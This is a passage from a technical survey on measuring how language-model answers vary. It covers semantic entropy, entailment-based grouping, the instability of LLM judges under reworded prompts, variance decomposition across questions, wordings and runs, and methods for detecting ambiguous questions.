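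| Change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 29% |
| Swapping who does what to whom | 21% |
| Leaving out a detail | 10% |
| Using a more general word | 9% |

The errors depend heavily on how differently the true paraphrase is worded. On a combined accuracy score, the best model got 0.95 with paraphrases that shared most of their words and 0.80 with ones that shared fewer.

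Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in working software. One system used embeddings to stop rewrites from changing the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of 56 such changes. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", and the two scored 0.96 for similarity. The system's cutoff of 0.60 was far too low, since every altered instruction scored above 0.83. But even the best cutoff, chosen using the test data, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

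Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications with language models. By default, the grader marks an answer correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. It accepted between 43 and 85 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

Embeddings may still contain information about negation despite these failures. In natural writing, a reversed instruction shares more words with the original than a faithful restatement does. When Frias compared pairs with this imbalance, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every restatement. When both kinds of pair shared about the same number of words, the two best set-ups had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs of each type, all from one project. The unbalanced comparison is still more relevant to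 grouping a model's answers, because an experimenter can't control how many words the answers share.

The choice of cutoff also matters for ordinary answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to produce 100 answers to each of 131 questions with several right answers. A person sorted the answers by meaning, and the team checked how often automatic grouping agreed with the person about whether two answers belonged together. When the team raised the maximum distance between neighbouring answers from 0.05 to 0.15, agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.66 on questions where the person had found more than one group.

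### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, based semantic entropy on the same two-way entailment check that researchers use on rewordings. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other in the context of the question, the answer joins that group. If it matches none, it starts a new group.
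3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the groups.

For a question *x*, the probability of a group *c* is the sum over the answers *s* in it:

*p*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *x*)

The semantic entropy is then summed over the groups:

SE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) log *p*(*c* | *x*)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers. Merging the first two gives groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

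Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also compute semantic entropy without them, using the share of sampled answers in each group instead. If nine of ten answers are "Paris" in some form, that group gets a probability of 0.9.

Papers use the same name for different estimates. The approximation that Kuhn and colleagues print averages −log *p*(*c* | *x*) over the groups, counting each group once however common it is. This gives 1.20 for the Paris example instead of 0.33. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also groups answers by two-way entailment but averages over the sampled answers, so common groups count more. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable even when the groups are identical.

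#### How often the groups are wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 outputs by hand and found that the entailment test was 92.7 percent accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The test did worse on McCabe and colleagues' questions. Where there was more than one group, it agreed with the person on 85 percent of answer pairs. At that rate, it would wrongly join or separate about seven of the 45 pairs that ten answers make. Where all the answers meant the same, it still separated 11 percent of pairs. When GPT-4o-mini judged entailment instead, it agreed with the person on 84 percent of pairs where there was more than one group, and separated 20 percent where all the answers meant the same.

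Many wrong splits happen because one answer is longer than the other. "The capital is Canberra, which was founded in 1913" entails "The capital is Canberra", but the reverse is not true because the shorter answer omits the founding date. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a case in which several answers correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. The test put them in separate groups, and the entropy was near its maximum even though almost all the answers agreed on the capital. Hoche and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths and found an average entailment score of only 0.29.

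One remedy is to extract the short answer from each response before comparing them. This works for a question about the capital of Australia, but it can remove useful information from answers to ambiguous questions. If a model replies "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film", a program that keeps only "Sterling Holloway" discards half of a complete answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to include the question in the entailment model's input. Kuhn and colleagues include it because "Paris" alone isn't a statement that can entail anything. But in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, wrapping each answer in a question-and-answer template made even nearly identical answers fail the entailment test, probably because the classifier was trained on ordinary sentences. McCabe and colleagues left the question out. The best choice may depend on the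 classifier, so it is safer to check a sample of groups by hand than to copy a setting from another study.

#### Cutoffs and order

An entailment classifier gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neither. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if entailment is the most probable label in both directions. *BEACON* (2026) requires an entailment probability of at least 0.5 each way. If the probabilities in both directions are 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neither and 0.15 for contradiction, the answers are equivalent under the first rule but not the second.

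The order of the answers can also affect the entropy. Suppose the classifier treats "around 1993" as equivalent to both "the early 1990s" and "the mid-1990s", but not those two as equivalent to each other. If "around 1993" comes first, all three answers go in one group, and the entropy is 0. If "the early 1990s" comes first, "around 1993" goes in its group but "the mid-1990s" starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64.

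The only direct measurement of this effect here comes from computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) took ten answers to each of 100 programming problems and grouped them in ten random orders, for two models and two programming languages. The resulting scores correlated above 0.82 in all twelve settings and above 0.94 in ten of them. Order therefore made little difference overall, but it may matter more for loosely worded answers, such as the dates above, than for code.

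#### Too few answers

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, a small sample gives too low an entropy because it misses some of the answers the model can produce. McCabe and colleagues calculate that a sample of ten answers should be expected to miss at least one group when there are more than four groups, if the most common group is twice as likely as the second, three times as likely as the third, and so on.

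One method adapts a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If *n* answers fall into *k* groups and *f* of them contain a single answer, the estimated total number of groups is *kn*/(*n* − *f*). For ten answers in groups of six, two, one and one, this gives 40/8, or five groups, one of which has not appeared. A refined version brought the entropy calculated from ten answers closer to the figure from 100 answers for every model and dataset tested.

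The correction is sensitive to wrong splits. If one of the answers that appear only once is a wordy version of the most common answer, the correct groups contain seven, two and one, and the estimate should be 3.3 instead of 5.

### An LLM judge with a definition of equivalence

An LLM judge reads two answers, usually with the question, and decides whether they are equivalent under the experimenter's instructions. This method can handle differences that no general similarity measure can settle. For example, "1993" and "December 1993" may be equivalent in a history quiz but not in a question that asks for the month.

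*FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark about US drug labels, gives an example of such instructions. Its judge must reject a dose unless the key numbers match those in the reference, but it may ignore small differences in format, such as "once daily 5 mg" instead of "5 mg once daily". An answer can also be wrong if it omits an important restriction on which patients may take the drug. These rules would put answers of "5 mg" and "50 mg" in different groups, however similar their wording.

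Asking for a general similarity score works less well. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), language models rated the similarity of pairs of reports out of 10. Some pairs were identical except for one negation, such as "broken arm" and "no broken arm". Llama 3.1 did best but still tended to score these pairs too high. In a single score, a long stretch of matching text can outweigh one decisive word, so the prompt should ask the judge about the facts that have to match.

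An experimenter should test the judge on several kinds of error, because good results on one kind are weak evidence of good results on another. *MedFabric* (2026) altered medical statements and checked whether a detector with access to the source text noticed. The detector caught 76.5 percent of changed numbers but only 58.8 percent of negations. In Frias's test, by contrast, the embedding system did worse with quantities than with negations.

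#### When the judge's own prompt changes

A judge is a language model, so its verdicts can depend on how its instructions are worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five models as judges on 12 datasets. For each judging task, they had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of an existing prompt, which people reviewed. They sampled the judges' verdicts with almost no randomness.

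The prompts had embedding similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, but agreement between the resulting verdicts ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same prompt was run five times, agreement was 0.89, so randomness explains little of the disagreement.

Two of the tasks are similar to comparing answers. In one, the judge scores an answer from 1 to 5 against a reference, and in the other it scores the extent to which two texts contain the same information. The table shows agreement across the five wordings.

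| Judge | Correctness against a reference | Same content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.85 | 0.32 |

GPT-oss-120B was very consistent on the first task and inconsistent on the second, so a judge that is stable for one purpose needs to be checked again for another. The measure also treats scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing as much as scores of 1 and 5, which may make the judges look less stable than they would if they only chose between "same" and "different".

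Similarity between two prompts did not predict how well their verdicts agreed (the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero). This is limited evidence against the similarity measure, because nearly all the scores fell within a range of 0.03, and even a useful measure would have trouble predicting anything from such small differences. The result does show that a similarity above 0.9 does not guarantee stable verdicts.

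Some of the prompts may also have differed in meaning. People who compared them rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, which is high but doesn't rule out real differences. In the published example, the judge decides whether a response is "understandable" under one prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the other. A dense legal paragraph could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

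Subasic and colleagues answer this objection in part by giving the same reworded instructions to ten people. Agreement was 0.80 for the people and averaged 0.40 for the models across judging tasks. The gap suggests that differences in meaning don't explain all of the models' instability. But its size is uncertain, because the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1 and give the models' average as 0.24 elsewhere in the paper.

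The instability can change which model appears best. When the judge graded answers to SQuAD v2, a reading test, 43 percent of the models' positions changed between prompts. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one of the dialogue tasks, the ranking never changed.

Grading was much steadier in Hua and colleagues' study. Regrading ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash changed most models' average accuracy by at most 0.002. But the two studies tested different things. Hua and colleagues changed the judge but not the wording of its instructions, and deciding whether a reply picks the right option is easier than scoring an open answer from 1 to 5.

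Subasic and colleagues recommend running the judge with all five wordings and using the verdict that more than half of them share. On three datasets, these verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for the average of the five scores. Much of the gain seems to come from dropping difficult items, since about 41 percent of items on tasks with more than two possible scores had no majority. Using the average score for just those items gave worse results than using it for every item on two of the three datasets. A split among the wordings is still a useful sign that a person should look at the item.

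### Distance and validity

Even a perfect method for comparing two answers would not show whether they are valid, because that depends on the question and the facts. The table shows all the combinations of similarity and validity for the snake question.

| Pair of answers | Same meaning? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" | Yes | Both |
| "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson" | No | Both |
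| "Scarlett Johansson" and "Bill Murray" | No | Only the first |
| "Bill Murray" and "Ben Kingsley" | No | Neither |
| "Bill Murray" and "It was Bill Murray" | Yes | Neither |

Two right answers can differ more from each other than a wrong answer differs from a right one. AmbigQA accepts both November 4 and November 16, 2001 as release dates for the first Harry Potter film. "November 6, 2001" is wrong, but it differs from each of them by only one digit. A method that treated all three dates as the same answer would hide both the ambiguity and the error.

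Similarity to a reference answer is some evidence of correctness. In *From Small to Large* (2026), medical answers that an LLM judge marked correct had an average embedding similarity of 0.695 to the reference. In a second task, where models reconstructed a question, the average was 0.571 for accepted attempts and 0.431 for rejected ones. But a cutoff of 0.6 would pass the average correct answer in the first task and fail it in the second.

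Hoche and colleagues' improved comparison method takes correctness into account when measuring the distance between answers. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had an LLM judge mark each one right or wrong, and trained an encoder to place right answers to the same question close together and wrong ones further away. The encoder reads the question along with each answer, so it can learn which fact matters.

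The training treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning, which is wrong for ambiguous and multi-answer questions. If the answer key for the snake question accepts both actors, training teaches the encoder to represent "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson" similarly, and a model that alternates between them will look certain. If the key lists only Holloway, the training treats Johansson as an error. The reported gains are in detecting errors, so they don't show whether the encoder distinguishes different valid answers.

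It is safer to group answers by meaning first and then check each group against the valid answer set. Suppose ten replies to the snake question name Holloway five times, Johansson three times and Murray twice. These replies form three groups, and the eight that name Holloway or Johansson are valid.

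## Splitting the variation among questions, wordings and repeated runs

After grouping a model's answers by meaning, an experimenter can measure how much of their variation comes from the wording by running each wording several times. If the model runs only once per wording, and names Sterling Holloway under one wording of the snake question and Scarlett Johansson under another, the experimenter can't tell whether the new wording changed the answer or the model alternates between the two names whatever the wording.

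### The law of total variance

A crossed design has several questions, several wordings of each question and several runs of each wording. Suppose an experimenter runs three wordings of the snake question many times, scoring each answer 1 for Holloway and 0 for Johansson. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For scores of 0 and 1, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of 1s.

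| Wording | Share naming Holloway | Variance within the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| "In The Jungle Book, who voiced the snake?" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Who was the snake's voice in The Jungle Book?" | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The overall share is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Of that, 0.143 is the average variance within a wording, and 0.107 is the variance of the three shares around 0.5. Differences between wordings therefore account for 43 percent of the total.

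The parts always add up, by the law of total variance. Write *Y* for a score, μ for the overall mean and μ*w* for the mean under wording *w*. The distance of any score from the overall mean splits into two steps:

*Y* − μ = (*Y* − μ*w*) + (μ*w* − μ)

Squaring this gives the square of each step plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because the scores under a given wording lie as far above their own mean as below it. With E for an average, this leaves

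Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *w*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *w*])

The first term on the right is the variation among runs of the same wording, and the second is the variation among the wordings' averages. With many questions, *Y* usually records whether an answer is correct, and applying the same step again gives three parts:

total variance = variance among questions + average variance among wordings of a question + average variance among runs of a wording

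### Answers as vectors

Scores of 0 and 1 are enough for two answers, but a model may give many. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, turned each answer into a vector and added up the variance in every dimension. The law holds in each dimension separately, so it also holds for the sum:

*U*total = *U*runs + *U*wordings

Here *U*total is the average squared distance of the answers from their common center. *U*runs is the average squared distance between an answer and the center of all answers to the same wording, and *U*wordings is the average squared distance of those wording centers from the common center. Cox and colleagues call *U*wordings epistemic uncertainty and *U*runs aleatoric uncertainty.

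Vectors can place two answers that nearly agree close together instead of in separate groups. But any mistakes in the vectors also affect the split. If "5 mg" and "50 mg" lie close together, a wording that changes the dose will seem to have little effect. Giving each answer group its own dimension avoids this, provided the groups are right.

To express the result as a single number, Cox and colleagues divide the wording part by the total:

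wording share = (*U*wordings + ε) / (*U*total + 2ε)

The constant ε, set at 0.0001, prevents division by zero when every answer agrees. In that case the formula gives a wording share of exactly 0.5, even though the answers do not vary.

### The share that chance alone produces

Even if wording has no effect on a model's answers, the wording share will usually be above zero, because averages of a few runs differ by chance. Suppose such a model answers four wordings of the snake question three times each, and names Holloway six times and Johansson six times. There are 924 equally likely ways to arrange those names among the 12 runs. The wording share is 11 percent in 53 percent of the arrangements, 33 percent in 23 percent of them, and 56 percent in another 23 percent. In the remaining six arrangements, each wording gets the same name all three times, and the share is 100 percent. The average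 share across all 924 arrangements is 27 percent.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let there be *w* wordings with *r* runs each, so *wr* answers in all, with variance σ². If wording has no effect, the answers under each wording are a random draw of *r* from the *wr*. The standard result for draws without replacement is that the mean of such a draw has variance

(σ²/*r*) × (*wr* − *r*)/(*wr* − 1) = σ² × (*w* − 1)/(*wr* − 1)

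Dividing by σ² gives an expected wording share of (*w* − 1)/(*wr* − 1). This is exact if the answers vary at all and the experimenter computes population variances, which divide by the number of values rather than by that number minus one.

Cox and colleagues use a simpler baseline of 1/*r*. The exact baseline is lower when there are few wordings and approaches 1/*r* as their number grows. With two wordings and six runs of each, the exact baseline is 9.1 percent and the simpler one is 16.7 percent. The simpler baseline therefore makes a given share look less remarkable than it is.

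The table compares both baselines with the shares that Cox and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B. They used 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), and always collected 12 answers per question. "Base" is the model before chatbot training, and "chat" is the model after. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how the measure behaves.

| Wordings × runs | Baseline 1/*r* | Exact baseline | TriviaQA: base / chat | NQ: base / chat |
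|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 34.0% / 38.0% | 25.5% / 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 38.0% / 40.7% | 32.0% / 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 27.3% | 44.2% / 46.3% | 40.3% / 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 52.8% / 53.5% | 53.4% / 54.6% |

The same base model's wording share on TriviaQA rises from 34.0 to 52.8 percent down the table. A wording share is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings and runs were used to calculate it.

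Every measured share is above both baselines, but questions with no variation may explain much of the excess. Cox and colleagues define the share for a single question, so the published figures are probably averages over questions. Each question on which all 12 answers agreed would then contribute 50 percent. If a model ignored wording and all its answers agreed on half of the questions, its average share with two wordings and six runs of each would be about 30 percent, higher than the base model's 25.5 percent on NQ.

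This can't explain the last row, where all four shares are above 50 percent. Some real sensitivity to wording must remain there, but it looks much smaller than the first row suggests.

Cox and colleagues also conclude that chatbot training made the chat model more sensitive to wording, because its shares are higher. The pattern of the gaps casts doubt on this. On TriviaQA, the chat model's share is 4.0 points higher with two wordings but only 0.7 points higher with six, whereas a small real difference in sensitivity should raise the share by about the same amount in both designs. The gap would shrink if the chat model had more questions with no variation, because their share of 50 percent is far above the baseline with two wordings and close to it with six. Tomov and colleagues found that chat models tend to repeat themselves. Leaving the questions with no variation out of the average would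 show whether the difference is real.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variation in correctness for eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made 15 kinds of edit to the prompts. Some edits added typing errors or deleted common words, some put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text, and others added context such as a persona. In three of the 15, GPT-4o paraphrased the question.

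Each model answered the original and each edited version of every question once. Romanou and colleagues recorded the results in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version, using 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the row averages is the part of the total variance attributed to questions, and the average variance within rows is the part attributed to wordings.

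Wordings accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models, including the larger ones, and questions accounted for the rest. In the two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, wordings accounted for over 25 percent. Repeated runs have no share of the variance because Romanou and colleagues assume that a model answers the same prompt the same way each time.

That assumption is sound when a program reads a model's choice directly from the probabilities of the options, which is how Romanou and colleagues describe testing the open models. It is weaker for commercial models, whose answers can change between identical calls even with random sampling off. If answers vary between runs, the grid counts that variation as an effect of wording. With one run per wording, the chance baseline (*w* − 1)/(*wr* − 1) equals 1, so all the variation on a question is attributed to wording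 even if wording caused none of it. For this reason, Romanou and colleagues call their wording share an upper bound.

It is an upper bound only on changes between right and wrong answers. A model that switches from one wrong option to another when a question is reworded is sensitive to wording, but the grid shows no change.

A high wording share can also come from very few errors. If a model answers 100 questions in two wordings each and gets 199 of the 200 versions right, half of its variance lies within the one question it gets wrong in one wording, so its wording share is 50 percent. Romanou and colleagues note that the commercial models have less total variance, so their 25 percent reflects less instability than the same share would for a weaker model.

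Guessing also raises the wording share. A model that chose at random under each of 16 versions would get a wording share of about 94 percent. This may explain why wordings accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on the very hard science questions of GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that modern models perform similarly on these benchmarks, so the main remaining difference is their sensitivity to the prompt. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing seems a more likely cause for GPQA.

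The result also depends on the choice of edits. GPT-5 lost 5.0 points of accuracy with paraphrases and nothing with padding. Qwen3-32B, when given worked examples, lost 6.8 points with padding and gained 1.1 with paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher edits would raise every model's share, so the figures can be used to rank models tested with the same edits but don't measure a fixed property of any model.

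Some of the edits are already harsh, since the typing-error program has a 50 percent chance of altering each word by default. GPT-5, as a judge, found only five cases among 2,400 in which an edit to words removed information needed for the original answer. That is surprisingly few, given that only 63 percent of prompts kept their task in Liu, Yang and colleagues' test of severe typing errors, although answer options may help a reader work out a garbled question.

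Variation among repeated runs can be too large to ignore, especially in open-ended writing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) ran each prompt repeatedly. Prompts accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the originality of the output, the choice of model for 41 percent and repeated runs for 11 percent. For the amount of output, prompts accounted for 4 percent, the choice of model for 51 percent and repeated runs for 34 percent. An experimenter who ran each prompt once would have wrongly attributed that 34 percent to prompts or models.

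### How many wordings and runs a study needs

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, helps to plan such studies. A student's mark depends on the tasks and the examiner as well as on ability, so testers estimate how much each contributes and then calculate how many tasks and examiners they need. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts the method to language models. For one model at one sampling temperature, with *N* questions, *V* wordings that apply to every question and *R* runs, the formula for the variance of the average score simplifies to

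σ²question/*N* + σ²wording/*V* + σ²question×wording/(*NV*) + σ²run/(*NVR*)

The second term covers wordings that are better or worse overall, and the third covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Adding questions reduces every term except the second, which only adding wordings can reduce. Adding runs reduces only the last term, which is usually small already.

Suppose the four variances are 0.10, 0.002, 0.05 and 0.05, and the budget allows 1,000 answers. The table shows the standard error of the average score, which is the square root of the formula.

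| Questions × wordings × runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 10 | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 × 1 × 1 | 4.7 points |
| 100 × 5 × 2 | 3.9 points |
| 100 × 10 × 1 | 3.6 points |
| 200 × 5 × 1 | 3.2 points |

Using all ten runs on a single wording is the worst way to allocate them. It would also make the result look more precise than it is, because an experimenter can't measure the variation between wordings with only one.

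Messing applied the method to 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences among questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the average score, and all the components involving prompts together accounted for 2.7 percent. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across the prompts.

Messing's percentage and Brittlebench's measure different things, so they need not conflict, even though differences in wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU in Brittlebench. Brittlebench divided the variance of individual answers, while Messing divided the variance of an average, in which gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancel. Messing's prompts also had to keep the same task and answer format, which excludes many of Brittlebench's edits.

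A fifth prompt shows how much that requirement matters. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote long replies and many were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variation due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent. Pecher and colleagues found the same effect with minimal prompts, and here one underspecified prompt among five was enough to change the conclusion.

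When an LLM judge grades the outputs, the choice of judge can matter more than the prompt wording. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the projected standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5 percent.

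Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method for researchers who use language models to score learners' writing. The data are simulated, with variances Kishore chose in advance, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave. Three simulated models scored 120 pieces of writing using four versions of the same instructions, with five runs each.

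Agreement among runs of the same prompt and model, the usual check, was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The generalizability coefficient, which also has a maximum of 1, is the variance among the pieces of writing divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance that can change their ranking. It was only 0.74 for one run of one prompt on one model. Five runs raised it to 0.78, but four prompts raised it to 0.84, and two prompts on each of two models to 0.88.

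Many studies of wording test one model and don't aim to generalize to others. For such studies, the model's own way of ranking the texts can count as part of the signal, and Kishore's variances then give a coefficient of 0.84 for one call, 0.90 for five runs of one wording and 0.96 for one run of each of five wordings.

Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. Four are too few to estimate how much results vary between wordings. In the simulation, the estimate of the prompts' overall effect was 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

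The advice to use more wordings rather than more runs applies to average scores. An experimenter who wants to split the variation needs at least two runs of every wording, and many more to judge a single question. Suppose a model ignores wording and divides its answers evenly between two names. With four wordings and three runs of each, wording will still appear to account for 27 percent of the variation on average, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. With ten wordings and ten runs of each, the average falls to 9 percent and the standard deviation to about 4 points. An experimenter could use the larger design to detect a moderate effect on one question, but the smaller design is useful only for averages over many questions.

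Sometimes no practical number of runs is enough to tell wordings apart. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines how many brands a model names when asked for recommendations. When Gemini answered five versions of one question five times each, the coefficient for telling the versions apart was only 0.27. Reaching 0.80 would take an estimated 56 runs, but the uncertainty ranged from 19 runs to no finite number. In 35 percent of the random resamples of the data, the versions did not differ at all, so no number of runs could separate them.

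### Model fault or ambiguous question

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's answers change with the wording of a question. Cox and colleagues treat it as a fault in the model. In their view, the answer to a question depends on its meaning, so a model that has learned the meaning should give the same spread of answers under every wording. If it doesn't, they call this overfitting, because the model has learned particular strings of words too closely.

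Taparia and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity, the entropy of the answers to five rewordings, but call it input ambiguity. They interpret a high value as a sign that the question is underspecified, although the clear Lloyd Webber question also scored well above zero.

The two measures differ because Taparia and colleagues take only one answer per wording, by greedy decoding. Suppose a model gives Holloway a probability of 52 percent under one wording and 49 percent under another, with the rest going to Johansson. Greedy decoding returns Holloway for the first wording and Johansson for the second, so the score is the highest possible for two answers. Many repeated runs would show that the wording accounts for only about 0.1 percent of the variation. Greedy decoding therefore detects near-ties between answers, which can occur because the question has two readings or because the model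 is guessing.

Cox and colleagues found some evidence that disagreement across wordings is associated with errors. They used the spread of GPT-3.5's answers to predict which ones were wrong. On TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings predicted errors slightly better (AUROC 0.849) than 12 answers to a single wording (0.835). Twelve answers spread over four wordings predicted them better still (0.874).

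Taparia and colleagues' results fit this view better than their label for the score does. They tested the score only as a predictor of errors, and their data don't record which questions are ambiguous. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.705 for Llama 3 8B and 0.761 for Gemma 3 27B. The failure rate was 17 percent for questions with low scores for both wording and random sampling, and 83 percent for those with high scores for both. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the wording score's AUROC was close to chance for Llama (0.518) and well below it for Gemma (0.334), so Gemma's wrong answers tended to vary less with wording than its correct ones.

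Their study also can't rule out that the wording score reflects gaps in the models' knowledge. To measure those gaps separately, they trained five slightly different copies of each model and looked for disagreement among them. On TriviaQA, that disagreement predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 for both models. The gaps must have shown up somewhere else, and the wording score is an obvious candidate.

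Neither study tested its interpretation on questions known to be clear or ambiguous. Cox and colleagues used Natural Questions, a dataset in which many questions are ambiguous, but didn't separate the ambiguous ones from the rest. Their standard is reasonable for an ambiguous question if every rewording leaves all the readings equally likely. If one version favors a reading, as "played" does in the snake question, a good model's answers should shift.

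### Detecting ambiguity with small edits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) test the ambiguity interpretation most directly in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, because their questions are labeled for ambiguity. They expect answers to a clear question to stay stable under small edits, and answers to an ambiguous one to change as the edits push the model toward different readings.

One version of their method uses fixed rules to edit the question. It replaces a word with a dictionary synonym, changes "who's" to "who is" or "who" to "which person", or adds an opening such as "Hey so". Another version uses the model's internal signals to find the words that most affect its answer, then replaces those. Both versions pool the answers to the original and edited questions and compute a score that works roughly like a count of distinct meanings.

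They compared these detectors with four baselines: asking the model whether the question is ambiguous, semantic entropy, and two other measures of spread over ten repeated answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across three models for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Only Gemma 3 27B was used in both the text and image tests.

| Questions | Baselines | Fixed rules | Words chosen by internal signals |
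|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about a passage (Abg-CoQA) | 0.49–0.57 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.63 |
| AmbigQA with a Wikipedia passage | 0.49–0.56 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Unclear references in images (AQuA) | 0.36–0.72 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.71 |
| Unclear focus in images (VQ-FA) | 0.48–0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.59–0.64 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the detectors scored 0.61 to 0.64 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.59. Detection is still weak despite this improvement, most of which comes from the images in AQuA. On AmbigQA, fixed rules did little better than chance for two of the three models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long passage leads the model to settle on one reading. Added passages similarly made clarifying questions rarer in Su and Cardie's tests.

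The score measures total spread, which combines differences between wordings with ordinary variation between runs. Separating the two with the law of total variance would require several runs of each edited question.

### When the rewording picks a reading

Chen and colleagues use mechanical edits because a language model has to interpret a question before it can paraphrase it. If the question is ambiguous, the paraphrase may keep only the reading that the model chose. "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" might become "Who was the voice of Kaa in Disney's animated Jungle Book?", which leaves no ambiguity to detect.

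They tested this on AQuA with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles images. Replacing their edits with a language model's paraphrases lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. The spread of answers to ambiguous questions fell below the spread from repeated runs of the original question, which supports the explanation that paraphrasing removed some of the ambiguity.

A further test kept the rules the same and changed only what carried them out, a program or a language model. The program did better on all four datasets:

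| Questions | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| AmbigQA | 0.630 | 0.617 |
| AQuA | 0.755 | 0.715 |
| VQ-FA | 0.563 | 0.538 |

These differences are small. With the 200 questions sampled from Abg-CoQA, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.017 is weak evidence by itself. Their consistent direction is more persuasive, but the main evidence for the effect comes from one small model on one set of images.

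If the effect is general, it matters for both sides of the dispute, since Cox et al. and Taparia et al. both relied on paraphrases. An ambiguous question looks clear when all its paraphrases express the same reading. If they express different readings, as the passive versions of the telescope sentence do, the model looks unstable even though it is right each time.

Mechanical edits can change the meaning too. Chen and colleagues checked theirs by measuring embedding similarity. The average similarity was 0.88 or higher, which is weak evidence that the edits preserved the meaning.

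### Clear questions that are hard

The competing interpretations make different predictions once the experimenter knows both whether a question is clear and whether the model has the answer. The predictions in the table assume that the rewordings preserve every possible reading of the question and that there are enough runs to subtract the effect of chance.

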